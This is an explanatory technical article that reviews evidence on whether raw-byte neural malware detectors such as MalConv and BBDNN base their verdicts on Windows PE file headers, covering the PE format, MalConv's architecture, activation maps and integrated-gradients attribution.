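# Do raw-byte malware detectors rely on file headers? The attribution evidence

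## Windows executables and the networks that read their bytes

A raw-byte malware detector is a neural network that classifies a program as malicious or benign from the bytes of its file alone. It is a static detector, meaning that it does not run the program, and it is not given a list of suspicious signs. Most other static detectors use a parser to extract features from the file, such as the names of the functions the program calls, and then classify the program from those features. Raw-byte detectors skip the parser, which is appealing partly because malware authors often ignore the rules of the file format, and a parser that copes with every malformed file takes a lot of upkeep.

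The input to a raw-byte malware detector includes the program's compiled instructions, where one would expect to find signs of harmful behaviour, as well as headers, text, icons and padding. Training rewards only correct labels, so the network can learn to rely on any bytes that correlate with them. Most studies of which bytes a trained network uses have examined MalConv, published in 2017. In the best-known answer for MalConv, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) concluded that it decides mostly from the file header and almost ignores the sections that hold code and data. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) examined the same architecture in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* and found more weight on the code than on any of the other three regions they measured. The layout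 of a Windows program on disk and the way MalConv processes it help explain how one network can produce both results.

### The parts of a PE file

Windows programs, shared libraries (DLLs) and drivers use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers, followed by sections. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) gives the record of one small program of 33,334 bytes. The program's headers take up 1,024 bytes and its code 3,584, so about 86% of the file is neither.

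The first 64 bytes of a Windows executable are the DOS header, a leftover from the operating system that came before Windows. Kaitai Struct's *Microsoft PE (Portable Executable) file format*, a machine-readable specification, divides the header into a two-byte signature (the letters MZ), 58 bytes with no further structure, and a four-byte pointer to the start of the PE headers. Windows will not run the program if the signature or the pointer is wrong, but the 58 bytes between them have no effect on a modern system. After the DOS header comes the DOS stub, a tiny program that prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". The header and stub together are almost always 128 bytes long, according to OSDev Wiki, a reference site for operating system developers.

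A malware analyst learns almost nothing from this region. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that, apart from the signature and the pointer, its bytes are the same in every Windows executable and so cannot separate good programs from bad. Some linkers (the tools that assemble the final file) let a developer substitute another stub, and many older programs carried a complete DOS version of themselves there. An unusual stub might hint at which tool built the file, but it is hard to see how it could reveal what the program does.

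The PE headers begin with the COFF header, which gives the processor type, the number of sections, a timestamp, and whether the file is a program or a library. The optional header follows and, despite its name, is required for programs. It holds the address of the first instruction to execute, the amount of memory to reserve, the linker version, and pointers to further tables, including those for the functions the program imports from libraries, the functions it exports, and its digital signature. The section table comes last and gives the name, position, size and access permissions of each section.

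Windows cannot load the program without this information. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) describes loading in two stages. The kernel first checks the headers, works out the memory layout and maps the file into memory. Code inside the new process then corrects addresses, reads the import table, loads the libraries it lists and jumps to the program's first instruction. The official specification does not settle what should happen when a file breaks its rules, so it is not entirely clear which header values Windows requires. Nisi and colleagues modelled the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 and found that they accept different files.

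The PE headers give an analyst a summary of the program. In the record that Anderson and Roth print, the headers describe a command-line program with 41 imported functions, no exports and no digital signature. The timestamp corresponds to April 2013, although the file first appeared in January 2017. None of this would prove a program malicious, but such facts help identify malware, and people built detectors on them long before MalConv. One of these detectors, PE-Miner, used 189 features, including the libraries a program refers to and the sizes of its sections. Its makers aimed to catch more than 99% of malware with fewer than 1% false alarms.

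A detector that relies on the PE headers may have learned a valid sign of malware, but one that relies on the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header has almost certainly learned a spurious correlation. Such a feature predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on whether a program is harmful.

The sections follow the headers. By convention, compiled instructions go in a section named .text, initialised variables in .data, constants in .rdata, and icons, fonts and other interface material in .rsrc. Windows ignores these names and uses the section table instead. Obfuscated malware often has a renamed .text section or none, so Perasso and colleagues counted the first section marked as executable as the code.

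The code section can be the most informative part of the file, since an analyst can work out what the program does from its instructions. But many files are packed, meaning that a tool has compressed or encrypted most of the program and a short routine restores it at run time. The common packer UPX, for example, leaves a section of packed data, UPX1, and an empty section, UPX0, to unpack it into. A static detector that reads a packed file gets hardly any of the original instructions. Packing alone does not show whether a file is malicious, because plenty of legitimate software is packed too.

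Two kinds of unused or unclaimed space remain, slack and the overlay. Slack is the padding between sections. Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed block size, so the compiler fills the gap after the previous section, usually with zeros. In Anderson and Roth's example, the code section takes up 3,584 bytes on disk but only 3,270 in memory, which leaves 314 bytes of slack. The overlay is whatever follows the last section. It lies outside the boundaries that the headers define, and Windows does not need it to run the program. Slack ordinarily contains nothing of interest to an analyst, but an overlay may, since a program can open its own file and read data from the end of it.

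### MalConv, layer by layer

In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues designed MalConv to take in an entire program of up to two million bytes, which no earlier sequence classifier they knew of could do. The design had to allow for the loose layout of PE files, which must begin with the DOS header but can have their other parts almost anywhere, as long as the pointers agree. It also had to limit memory use, because two million input positions quickly exhaust a graphics card's memory.

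The network first turns the file into a sequence of fixed length. It pads short files with a special symbol, added to the 256 possible byte values, and cuts off long files at the fixed length. An embedding layer then replaces each symbol with eight numbers, which the network learns during training. Raff and colleagues used an embedding because using the byte values directly would have implied that byte 80 resembles byte 81 more than it resembles byte 200. This is not necessarily true, since the same value can be part of an instruction, a letter or a pixel.

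Next comes the one convolutional layer. It divides the sequence into windows of 500 bytes and moves forward by 500 bytes at a time, so the windows do not overlap. Each window is now a list of 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers, written $e_t$ for window $t$. The layer has 128 filters, and each of them computes two weighted sums of those numbers. The second sum passes through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and acts as a gate on the first:

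$$a_{t,k} = (w_k \cdot e_t + b_k)\;\sigma(v_k \cdot e_t + c_k)$$

Here $a_{t,k}$ is the response of filter $k$ to window $t$, and the network learns the weights $w_k$ and $v_k$ and the constants $b_k$ and $c_k$. A gate near 0 suppresses the response and a gate near 1 lets it through.

Global max pooling then keeps, for each filter, only its largest response anywhere in the file:

$$m_k = \max_t a_{t,k}$$

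The network is left with 128 numbers, whatever the size of the program. A final dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The network classifies the program as malware if the score is at least 0.5.

Raff and colleagues tried many alternatives. Networks with up to 13 convolutional layers did worse. So did networks that averaged each filter's responses over the file, which they plausibly attribute to dilution, since a telling feature may occur only once in a program and the average covers thousands of windows. They also trained on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, which gave accuracies of up to 95% but often only 65–80% on new files. Most chunks of a malicious program contain nothing malicious, and a network that has to label them anyway ends up memorising them.

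Max pooling discards the position of each filter response by design, because the parts of a PE file can move freely. Position still has some effect, because if a stretch of code starts 100 bytes later in one file than in another, the window boundaries cut it in different places and the filters receive different input. Only a shift by a multiple of 500 bytes leaves the windows intact. The alignment never varies at the start of the file, and only there, so the DOS header always fills the first 64 positions of the first window.

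### How much of the file survives pooling

Most later studies examined a version of MalConv with an input limit of 1 MB, or 1,048,576 bytes, which holds 2,097 full windows of 500 bytes, with 76 bytes left over. Each of the 128 filters passes on only its strongest response, which comes from a single window. At most 128 windows therefore determine the score, and they contain 64,000 bytes, about 6% of a full input. The share falls to 3% for the original limit of 2 MB, where *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) counts 4,195 windows, including the last partial one. The true figure is often lower because two filters can respond most strongly to the same window.

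The 6% ceiling applies only to files that fill the input. Suciu and colleagues found that 55% of a random sample of 200 malware files were smaller than half a megabyte, and at that size the ceiling is already close to 13%. The 33,334-byte program in Anderson and Roth's record fits into 67 windows, so pooling could keep all of them. The other 2,030 windows contain only padding. Any given filter produces the same response to each of these, and that response may be its largest.

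The network still computes a response for every window in the remaining 94% of a large file, but drops those windows because others scored higher. If their bytes change enough, they can be selected instead. The verdict on a large program still rests on a small selection of short passages, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that these include code.

### The 2 MB original and the 1 MB version

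The smaller version comes from Anderson and Roth, who worked at the security company Endgame and needed a comparison for their own detector. Their main product was EMBER, a public dataset built on 1.1 million PE files, with 900,000 for training (300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and the rest unlabelled) and 200,000 for testing. Because copyright law prevents the sharing of most legitimate software, they released features and a fingerprint of each file but not the files, which they kept and used to train MalConv on the labelled examples. According to their release note, which the Hugging Face user cycloevan has reposted, they halved the input limit because a common graphics card of the time had too little memory for 2 MB. They also did not know whether the original had a special padding symbol, so the 257th symbol is certain only for their version.

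| | Original MalConv | 1 MB version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Raff and colleagues | Anderson and Roth |
| Input limit | 2 MB | 1 MB |
| Training files | 400,000, later 2,011,786 | 600,000 |
| Origin of the files | an anti-virus company | the files behind EMBER |
| Files per training step | 256 | 100 |
| Parameters, as reported | 134,632 | about 1 million |
| AUC on test files | 0.981 and 0.982 (two test sets, larger training set) | 0.998 |

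The parameter counts conflict. With an eight-number embedding, each of the 128 filters has two sets of 4,000 weights, which makes 1,024,000 weights in the filters alone. The published design therefore agrees with Anderson and Roth's figure, and the 134,632 looks like a mistake or a count of something else. The AUC figures are not comparable, so they do not conflict. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, and it depends heavily on which files are in the test.

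Anderson and Roth describe EMBER as a relatively easy dataset. They labelled a file benign if no anti-virus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did, and they left everything in between out of the labelled data. A network can presumably do well on EMBER with cruder cues than it would need for doubtful files. Their own detector, an ensemble of decision trees that used features from a parser, did slightly better than MalConv. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 93.0% of the malware, while MalConv caught 92.2%.

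Training data can also determine which features a network associates with benign files. Raff and colleagues chose not to train on a collection whose harmless files came mostly from a clean installation of Windows, because earlier models trained on such data had learned to recognise Microsoft software rather than benign software in general. Results for one trained copy of MalConv may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

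The evidence is concentrated on a few trained copies of MalConv. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) used Anderson and Roth's copy, as did *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020). Suciu and colleagues used it alongside a MalConv they had trained themselves on 12.5 million files. In 2025, Perasso and colleagues still used a MalConv with a 1 MB input trained on EMBER, together with BBDNN, a deeper network with a 100 KB input. Convenience probably explains much of this reuse, since anyone training a new copy on EMBER must first obtain the files.

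The EMBER dataset is aging. Its makers followed the first edition with a second, for which they chose harder files from 2018, and Elastic archived its EMBER repository in April 2026. Researchers still use EMBER: *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes it as a widely used benchmark and works with a classifier from the 2018 edition. The input limit was due to hardware. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory* (2020) introduced a way to compute the maximum with 116 times less memory, along with a successor to MalConv that uses this method and has no length limit.

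### Measuring which bytes matter

Activation analysis records which windows of bytes produce each filter's largest response. Attribution gives every input byte a number for its contribution to the score, relative to a neutral input called the baseline, which for MalConv is usually an empty file. Occlusion hides or replaces part of the file and measures how the verdict changes.

The methods differ in how finely they can divide the file, which matters at the start of a PE file. If the DOS header and stub take up 128 bytes and the PE headers follow immediately, MalConv's first window contains all 64 bytes of the DOS header and up to 372 bytes of the PE headers. Counting winning windows can't separate the two, but byte-level attribution can, and so can occlusion if the experimenter hides only one of them.

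## Where the strongest activations fall

Raff and colleagues first counted MalConv's winning windows in the paper that introduced the network. They wanted a detector that could also help an analyst understand a flagged file. Global max pooling made this fairly easy because each value it passes on comes from one identifiable 500-byte window. About 59% of the windows they counted lay in the headers and about 14% in sections named as code.

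In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) of the security company FireEye examined BBDNN, a deeper network than MalConv. They found that it had learned many of the features that experts build into detectors by hand, and they attributed MalConv's focus on headers to its shallow design. But they never varied the design while holding everything else constant, and their results suggest that the training data matters too.

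### The sparse class activation map

A class activation map, a technique from image recognition, marks the parts of a picture that raised the score of a particular class, such as "dog". Zhou and colleagues developed it in 2016 for networks that average each filter's responses over the whole picture. Every part of the picture can contribute to the score, so the map has values almost everywhere. For a program of two million bytes, a map like that would be too large for anyone to go through.

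Raff and colleagues adapted the technique to MalConv's max pooling. Each filter now contributes through a single window and the rest of the map is zero, which is why they called it a sparse class activation map. Suppose the final layer multiplies the pooled response $m_k$ of filter $k$ by a weight $u_{k,c}$ when it computes the score for class $c$, which is either malicious or benign. The value of window $t$ in the map for that class is then

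$$M_c(t) = \sum_{k:\,t_k = t} u_{k,c}\, m_k$$

where $t_k$ is the window that produced the largest response of filter $k$. The sum covers only the filters that responded most strongly to window $t$. The sign of the value gives the direction in which the window pushed the verdict. A "malicious region" is therefore a stretch of bytes that pushed towards the malicious verdict, and it can occur in a harmless file.

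### What Raff and colleagues counted

They applied the method to 224 files drawn at random from Group A, one of their two test sets. Its malware comes from VirusShare, a public collection. Its benign files come from a clean Windows installation, a source that Raff and colleagues had avoided for training, and from a few common applications such as Firefox. They chose Group A because a feature the network still uses on files from another source is less likely to be a quirk of its training data.

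They then used pefile, an open-source parser, to find which part of the file contained each region. The shares in this table, and the row for regions outside the listed parts, are calculated from their counts.

| Part of the file | Malicious regions | Share | Benign regions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE header | 15,871 | 60.5% | 11,183 | 58.0% |
| .rsrc (icons and other resources) | 3,315 | 12.6% | 2,653 | 13.8% |
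| .text (code) | 2,878 | 11.0% | 2,414 | 12.5% |
| UPX1 (packed data) | 697 | 2.7% | 596 | 3.1% |
| .data (variables) | 669 | 2.6% | 423 | 2.2% |
| CODE (another name for the code section) | 615 | 2.3% | 505 | 2.6% |
| .rdata (constants) | 383 | 1.5% | 243 | 1.3% |
| .reloc (addresses to correct on loading) | 214 | 0.8% | 77 | 0.4% |
| Elsewhere | 1,590 | 6.1% | 1,196 | 6.2% |
| Total | 26,232 | | 19,290 | |

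Raff and colleagues found the 58–61% in the header encouraging because they were comparing MalConv with an older kind of detector that checks whether a file contains particular short sequences of bytes, called byte n-grams. In earlier work on the same data, such a detector had drawn almost all its information from the PE header. MalConv took around 40% of its regions from elsewhere, including some from code, so it seemed to use a wider range of evidence.

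The same numbers are less encouraging given how small the headers are. In the small program that Anderson and Roth describe, the headers take up 1,024 bytes, which is two full MalConv windows and a small part of a third. That is about 0.05% of a two-million-byte input. Yet the table averages 71 malicious header regions per file, so in a typical program dozens of filters must have responded most strongly to the same two or three windows. MalConv was more varied than the n-gram detector, but it still concentrated very heavily on the start of the file.

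The table has no row for the DOS header, which shares the first window with the start of the PE headers. Some of the 58–61% may therefore come from bytes that Windows ignores.

The two rows of the original table add up to 45,522 regions, but with 128 filters and 224 files, the network can pick at most 28,672. Raff and colleagues must have counted many regions more than once. The most likely reason is that the network has one output for each class, and they made a separate map for each output. If so, and if each pick entered each map at most once, at least 16,850 picks are in both columns, which is 87% of all the benign regions.

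The shares in the table's two columns are so similar that they seem to confirm each other, but they may mostly describe the same windows. This possible overlap also weakens a conclusion about packed files. Raff and colleagues noticed that UPX1 sections had produced both malicious and benign regions, and suggested that MalConv may have avoided equating packing with malware, a mistake many detectors make. But if the same windows largely fill both columns, UPX1 would probably appear in both regardless of what the network had learned. Raff and colleagues hoped that better methods would confirm the result.

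The figure for code is also approximate. The .text and CODE sections together account for 13.3% of the malicious regions and 15.1% of the benign ones. But resource sections can also contain executable code, and some of the 6% elsewhere may lie in code sections with unusual names. The figure excludes UPX1 sections because their code is compressed. Code therefore accounts for at least an eighth of the regions and probably not much more than a fifth.

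### A winning window need not matter much

Raff and colleagues describe the header share as a share of the "information" that MalConv uses. The counts can't support that wording, because the table includes every region with a nonzero value in the map, however small.

In a hypothetical file, one filter has its strongest response, 0.9, in the header, and the final layer gives it a weight of 0.01. Another has its strongest response, 0.4, in the code, and a weight of 2. The header region adds 0.009 to the score and the code region adds 0.8, nearly ninety times as much, yet each counts as one region in the table. The real header regions may well have had large values, but the counts don't show whether they did. Adding up the values in each part of the file would have been a better measure.

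Even the value of a region can mislead, because max pooling keeps only a filter's largest response. Suppose a filter responds with 0.90 to a window in the header and 0.89 to a window in the code. The map assigns the whole contribution to the header, which makes the header look essential. But if someone blanked out the header window, the pooled response would fall by only 0.01, because the code window would then have the largest response. A count of winning windows can therefore show where the network found its evidence in the intact file, but only occlusion can show whether it could have found similar evidence elsewhere.

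In a sample of 200 malware files, Suciu and colleagues found that an average of 79% of the windows MalConv selected lay in the first half megabyte, a quarter of the 2 MB input. This partly reflects file length, because 55% of the files were shorter than half a megabyte and their windows could hardly have come from anywhere else. If all the selected windows in those short files lay inside the file, the longer files took about 53% of their windows from the first half megabyte. The share of their windows in the headers therefore can't have been much above half. The rest came from deep inside the program or past its end.

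### BBDNN and its three training runs

Coull and Gardner wanted to know what a network had learned and where it had learned it from. Their architecture is essentially one that Jeffrey Johns, also of FireEye, presented in 2017. It reads only the first 100 KB (102,400 bytes) of a file, and its embedding layer turns each byte into ten numbers. Five convolutional layers follow, each with a pooling layer, and a final dense layer produces the score.

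BBDNN's first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each 11 bytes wide, that move forward one byte at a time. Each filter produces 102,390 responses per file, while a MalConv filter would produce about 205 from the same bytes. BBDNN also pools over short stretches, whereas MalConv takes one maximum over the whole file. BBDNN's next layer can then combine neighbouring features into larger ones.

Coull and Gardner trained three copies of this network. The small model trained on 7.27 million files, half of them malware, collected over five months of 2016. The baseline model trained on 15.62 million files, 20% of them malware, collected over two years and chosen to represent malware families evenly. The third model used the same files as the baseline but with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on a few features. All three then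 classified the same 16.55 million newer files from the summer of 2018.

| | Small | Baseline | Baseline with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training files | 7.27 million | 15.62 million | 15.62 million |
| Malware in the training files | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| F1 on the test files | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.869 |
| AUC on the test files | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Outliers among the 257 byte symbols | 13 | 31 | 158 |

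F1 combines the share of flagged files that are really malware with the share of malware that the model flags. By both measures, the small model did best and the model with dropout did worst, although more data and dropout are both supposed to help a network perform well on new files.

Coull and Gardner prefer the explanation that good detection depends on features specific to malware, and that more data and dropout pushed the network towards features that apply equally to both classes. They think it less likely that the dropout model simply needed more training, because its error on the validation files had stopped falling.

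The small model may have beaten the baseline partly because its training data resembled the test data. Like the test files, its training files were half malware, and Coull and Gardner did not balance them by malware family. The baseline's training files differed in both respects. This would not explain why dropout did so much harm, since the baseline and dropout models had identical training data.

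### From single bytes to short patterns

The lowest level Coull and Gardner examined was the embedding, which represents each byte value as ten numbers. The network can treat values with nearly the same numbers as interchangeable, while a value far from all the others is one it has learned to distinguish. Coull and Gardner used a clustering algorithm to find these outliers, and their number rose from 13 in the small model to 158 in the model with dropout. In the small and baseline models, most of the other values fell into a single cluster.

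The outliers in both the small and baseline models include the byte that begins a common form of the call instruction, the letters e, o and t, and the values 0 to 3. Coull and Gardner interpret these last four as codes for processor registers. They may be right, but 0 is also the usual padding byte, and small numbers are common throughout a program. A byte value alone does not show which of these uses the network learned, so the embedding is weak evidence that the network responds to code.

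The next level, the first convolutional layer, gives better evidence. Coull and Gardner disassembled six ransomware files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit families, translating the machine code back into readable instructions, and looked at what the most active filters had responded to. They found two main kinds of pattern.

Some of the strongest activations fell on text, especially the names of imported functions. One filter in the small model responded to the letters C and r and the @ sign, which picked out the names of several Windows encryption functions. A filter in the model with dropout responded only to the word "Directory". Other strong activations fell on short runs of instructions. One filter in the small model responded to almost any push instruction, which puts a value on the stack, while filters in the other two models responded only to more specific sequences. Some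 of these sequences are informative, since a series of pushes followed by a call typically calls a Windows function with several arguments.

Import names complicate any division between headers and content. They are often among the most useful facts about a program, and a traditional detector would treat them as metadata. But the names are normally stored inside a section, and the PE headers hold only a pointer to the table that leads to them. A count by location like the one for MalConv would therefore put them under .rdata or whichever other section contained them, not the headers.

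### Activations spread while accuracy falls

Coull and Gardner recorded the 100 strongest first-layer activations in each of 4,000 files, half malware and half benign. In the small model, the strongest activations for malware were concentrated near the start of the file, in the PE headers. They were more spread out in the baseline model and even more so in the model with dropout, where most were no longer in the headers. The distribution for benign files changed much less, though it also became less concentrated at the start in the dropout model.

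The model whose activations were most concentrated on the headers was also the most accurate. This does not prove that focusing on headers helps, because the training data also differed, but it suggests that a detector with more widely spread activations is not necessarily better.

For each model, the spread of the top 100 activations may mostly show where the bytes matched one filter's pattern. With 96 filters and 102,390 positions, each file produces over 9.8 million first-layer activations, so the top 100 are about a thousandth of a percent. In all three models, a single filter produced the vast majority of them. A filter's activations may be large only because its weights are large, and later layers can scale them down again.

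In the ransomware files, the most active filter in the model with dropout, number 55, responded only to slack that contained several bytes with the value 255. Slack occurs throughout a program, so if the same filter dominated in the 4,000 files, much of the apparent shift away from the headers was a shift towards padding rather than towards more meaningful features.

Coull and Gardner also report that malware produced many more of the strongest responses than benign files did in the small and baseline models, and about 55% of them in the model with dropout. This is puzzling, because taking 100 responses from each of 2,000 malicious and 2,000 benign files should give equal totals. Perhaps many benign files had fewer than 100 responses above zero. If not, the counting must have differed from the description. Either way, this result needs some caution.

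Another limitation is that the 4,000 files came from the baseline dataset, which also supplied the training files for two of the three models. A network can respond to files it was trained on in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Raff and colleagues had used files from a separate source.

### The features that reach the score

A strong response in the first layer has to pass through four more convolutional layers before it can affect the verdict. To measure what remained at the end, Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, an attribution method related to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compare a file with one neutral baseline. GradientSHAP compares it with many real files, chosen at random from a background set, and averages the results. The attribution of byte $i$ is

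$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\cdot \nabla_i f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the embedded file, $x'$ is an embedded background file, $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\nabla_i f$ measures how quickly the score changes with the embedding of byte $i$. The product adds up the ten embedding dimensions. Coull and Gardner used their 4,000 files as the background set, with 1,000 random samples, and then joined neighbouring bytes that pushed in the same direction into segments.

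They applied this to the six ransomware files and published a detailed account of one of them, the WannaCry worm. Most of the influential segments corresponded to something that a malware analyst would recognise:

- **Checksum.** The optional header has a field for a checksum of the file, and in WannaCry it was zero. The small and baseline models treated this as evidence of malware. A zero checksum is harmless in itself, but a large share of malware has an incorrect one.
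- **Digital signature.** The optional header also has an entry that points to the program's signature, and WannaCry has none. The network had learned to detect this absence.
- **Imported functions.** These included functions for opening a web address and for creating a Windows service, along with the import and export tables of a second program hidden inside the worm.
- **Section sizes.** The section table gave the .data section more than ten times as much space in memory as it occupied on disk.

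The checksum also shows how much training can change a feature's meaning. In the model with dropout, a nonzero checksum became evidence that a program was benign.

The oddest finding was that in several of the ransomware files, the Rich header was among the strongest evidence that the file was benign. Microsoft's linker places this block of data between the DOS stub and the PE headers. It records which tools built the program, but in a scrambled form that looks random. Coull and Gardner suggest that the network had learned to detect only the block's presence, from a fixed piece of text at its end. A file with a Rich header was built with Microsoft's tools, whereas a fair amount of malware is built with others, such as Delphi.

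They find it impressive that the network learned this, since experts also use the linker as a feature, but the correlation is close to spurious. The choice of linker doesn't affect whether a program is harmful, and in these files it suggested the wrong label because the ransomware authors had also used Microsoft's linker.

Coull and Gardner found no features based on instructions in their end-to-end analysis, although the first layer had filters for push, move and call instructions. This is the clearest example in either study of the difference between what activates a filter and what influences the network's output. If they had examined only the first layer, they could have concluded that the network relies on code and cited the disassembled instructions as evidence.

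The two levels of analysis give opposite results. In the first layer, the strongest responses to malware are spread further beyond the headers in the model with dropout than in the small model. In the end-to-end analysis, the small model's evidence was spread throughout the input, while the model with dropout based its malicious evidence on a few segments. The comparison is imperfect because one result comes from 4,000 files and the other from a handful of ransomware samples, but judging the three models by their first-layer activations alone would have reversed their order.

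### Whether the shallow design is to blame

Coull and Gardner close by comparing BBDNN with MalConv, and describe the two sets of results as in stark contrast. They report that Demetrio and colleagues found that nearly all of MalConv's most influential activations were in the headers and had little meaning. They attribute this to MalConv's single convolutional layer and global pooling, and they think a deeper network with enough training data learns features much like an expert's.

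Coull and Gardner are more cautious in the slides for their workshop talk, where they say that their findings "partly" contradict the earlier ones and that depth, the dataset and pooling in stages together appear to be key. A partial contradiction fits the evidence better, because most of the features they identified in WannaCry, including the checksum, the signature entry and the section sizes, are in the PE headers. So BBDNN also relied heavily on headers, and the disagreement is mainly about which header bytes mattered and whether they carried any meaning.

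The two networks differ in much more than depth:

| | MalConv | BBDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 1, gated | 5 |
| First-layer window | 500 bytes | 11 bytes |
| Step between windows | 500 bytes | 1 byte |
| Input limit | 1 MB | 100 KB |
| Labelled training files | 600,000 | 7.27 or 15.62 million |
| Attribution method | integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
| Compared with | an empty file | 4,000 real files |

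Any of these could contribute to the contrast, and the last row could explain much of it. GradientSHAP gives a byte no credit when it is the same in the background file, because $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero. The DOS header bytes that nearly all programs share will therefore score close to zero, however sensitive the network is to them. An empty file contains only padding symbols, so every real byte differs from it and can receive credit. GradientSHAP would tend to give more credit to fields that vary between programs, such as the checksum, even if both networks had learned the same thing.

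If the architecture is responsible, the step between windows seems at least as plausible a cause as depth. A MalConv filter has separate weights for each of the 500 positions in its window. An 11-byte function name can start at any of 490 positions within a window, or be split between two windows, and the filter would have to learn to recognise it in each case. This problem doesn't arise at the start of the file, where the alignment is fixed. A BBDNN filter moves one byte at a time, so it responds to the name in the same way wherever it occurs. A network with one convolutional layer and a step of one byte might focus much less on the headers than MalConv does, but neither study tested one.

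Other evidence suggests that architecture can't be the whole explanation. BBDNN had five convolutional layers in all three training runs, but the small model's strongest first-layer responses to malware were still in the PE headers. The runs differed in their training data and use of dropout. MalConv's results also vary. The copy that Raff and colleagues trained took around 40% of its regions from outside the headers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MalConv's design forces nearly all the influential activations into the headers, although Raff and colleagues used a different method from Demetrio and colleagues.

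Suciu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they tested the same architecture, MalConv, trained on three different datasets. When they added 10,000 specially computed bytes to the end of malware files, the evasion rate was 1% for the model with the smallest training set, 33% for the model trained on EMBER and 71% for the model with the largest. Copies of MalConv can therefore respond very differently to the same kind of change, so it is risky to attribute one copy's behaviour to the design they all share. The evasion rates do not measure which parts of a file each model relied on.

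Coull and Gardner did not investigate the effect of architecture, citing lack of space, and left it to future work. A proper test would train a shallow and a deep network on the same files with the same input limit, then apply the same attribution method to both. Raff and colleagues also trained deeper networks, but published region counts only for MalConv. According to Perasso and colleagues, Bose, Barao and Liu analysed MalConv's mechanisms again in 2020 and found further signs of useless features that could make it less robust. Perasso and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in 2025. They found that MalConv and BBDNN relied on code to a broadly similar degree when both were trained on EMBER, though the input limits still differed.

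## Integrated gradients applied to MalConv

Integrated gradients give every byte a signed number, positive if the byte pushed MalConv's score towards malicious and negative if it pushed the score towards benign. They can therefore show how strongly each 500-byte window affects the score and which of its bytes are responsible, which a count of winning windows cannot. Demetrio and colleagues applied the method to MalConv in 2019, and their paper is the main source of the claim that the network relies on file headers.

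They preferred integrated gradients to methods such as LIME, which varies the input in many small ways and trains a second, simpler model to imitate the network on those variants. That can take an enormous amount of computation when the input has about a million positions. Integrated gradients need only repeated gradient calculations on the network, but their results depend on the choice of baseline, and max pooling and byte inputs make them harder to interpret.

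### From gradients to integrated gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to an input measures how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly, so it can be near zero even for an important input once the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a malware detector's score is near its maximum or minimum, since a small change to any one byte then hardly moves the score.

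Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline $x'$, moving in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adding up the gradients on the way. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's score and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

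In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Even for the very simple function in the example above, the result changes from 0.9 with 20 steps to 0.993 with 300, if the gradient at the corner counts as 0. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in the score, and using more steps if they don't. Demetrio and colleagues cite the range of 20 to 300 but do not report how many steps they used or whether their attributions passed this check.

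Integrated gradients can expose spurious cues. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies questions by answer type, and found that the name "Charles" pushed it towards labelling a question as yes-or-no.

### What the axioms guarantee

Attribution methods are hard to test by experiment. If an attribution looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or the network may really rely on something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore began with what they call axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have.

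The first is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and get different scores, that feature must have a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule in the example above. Sensitivity also requires that a feature with no effect on the function anywhere have an attribution of zero.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. For example, Raff, Fleshman and colleagues introduced a memory-saving form of max pooling for MalConv in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory*. It leaves the output and the gradients unchanged, so integrated gradients are the same with or without it.

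Completeness is the property behind the recommended check:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

If a file scores 0.98 and the baseline scores 0, the attributions of all the file's bytes add up to 0.98. This makes it meaningful to compare the total attributions of different regions of the file.

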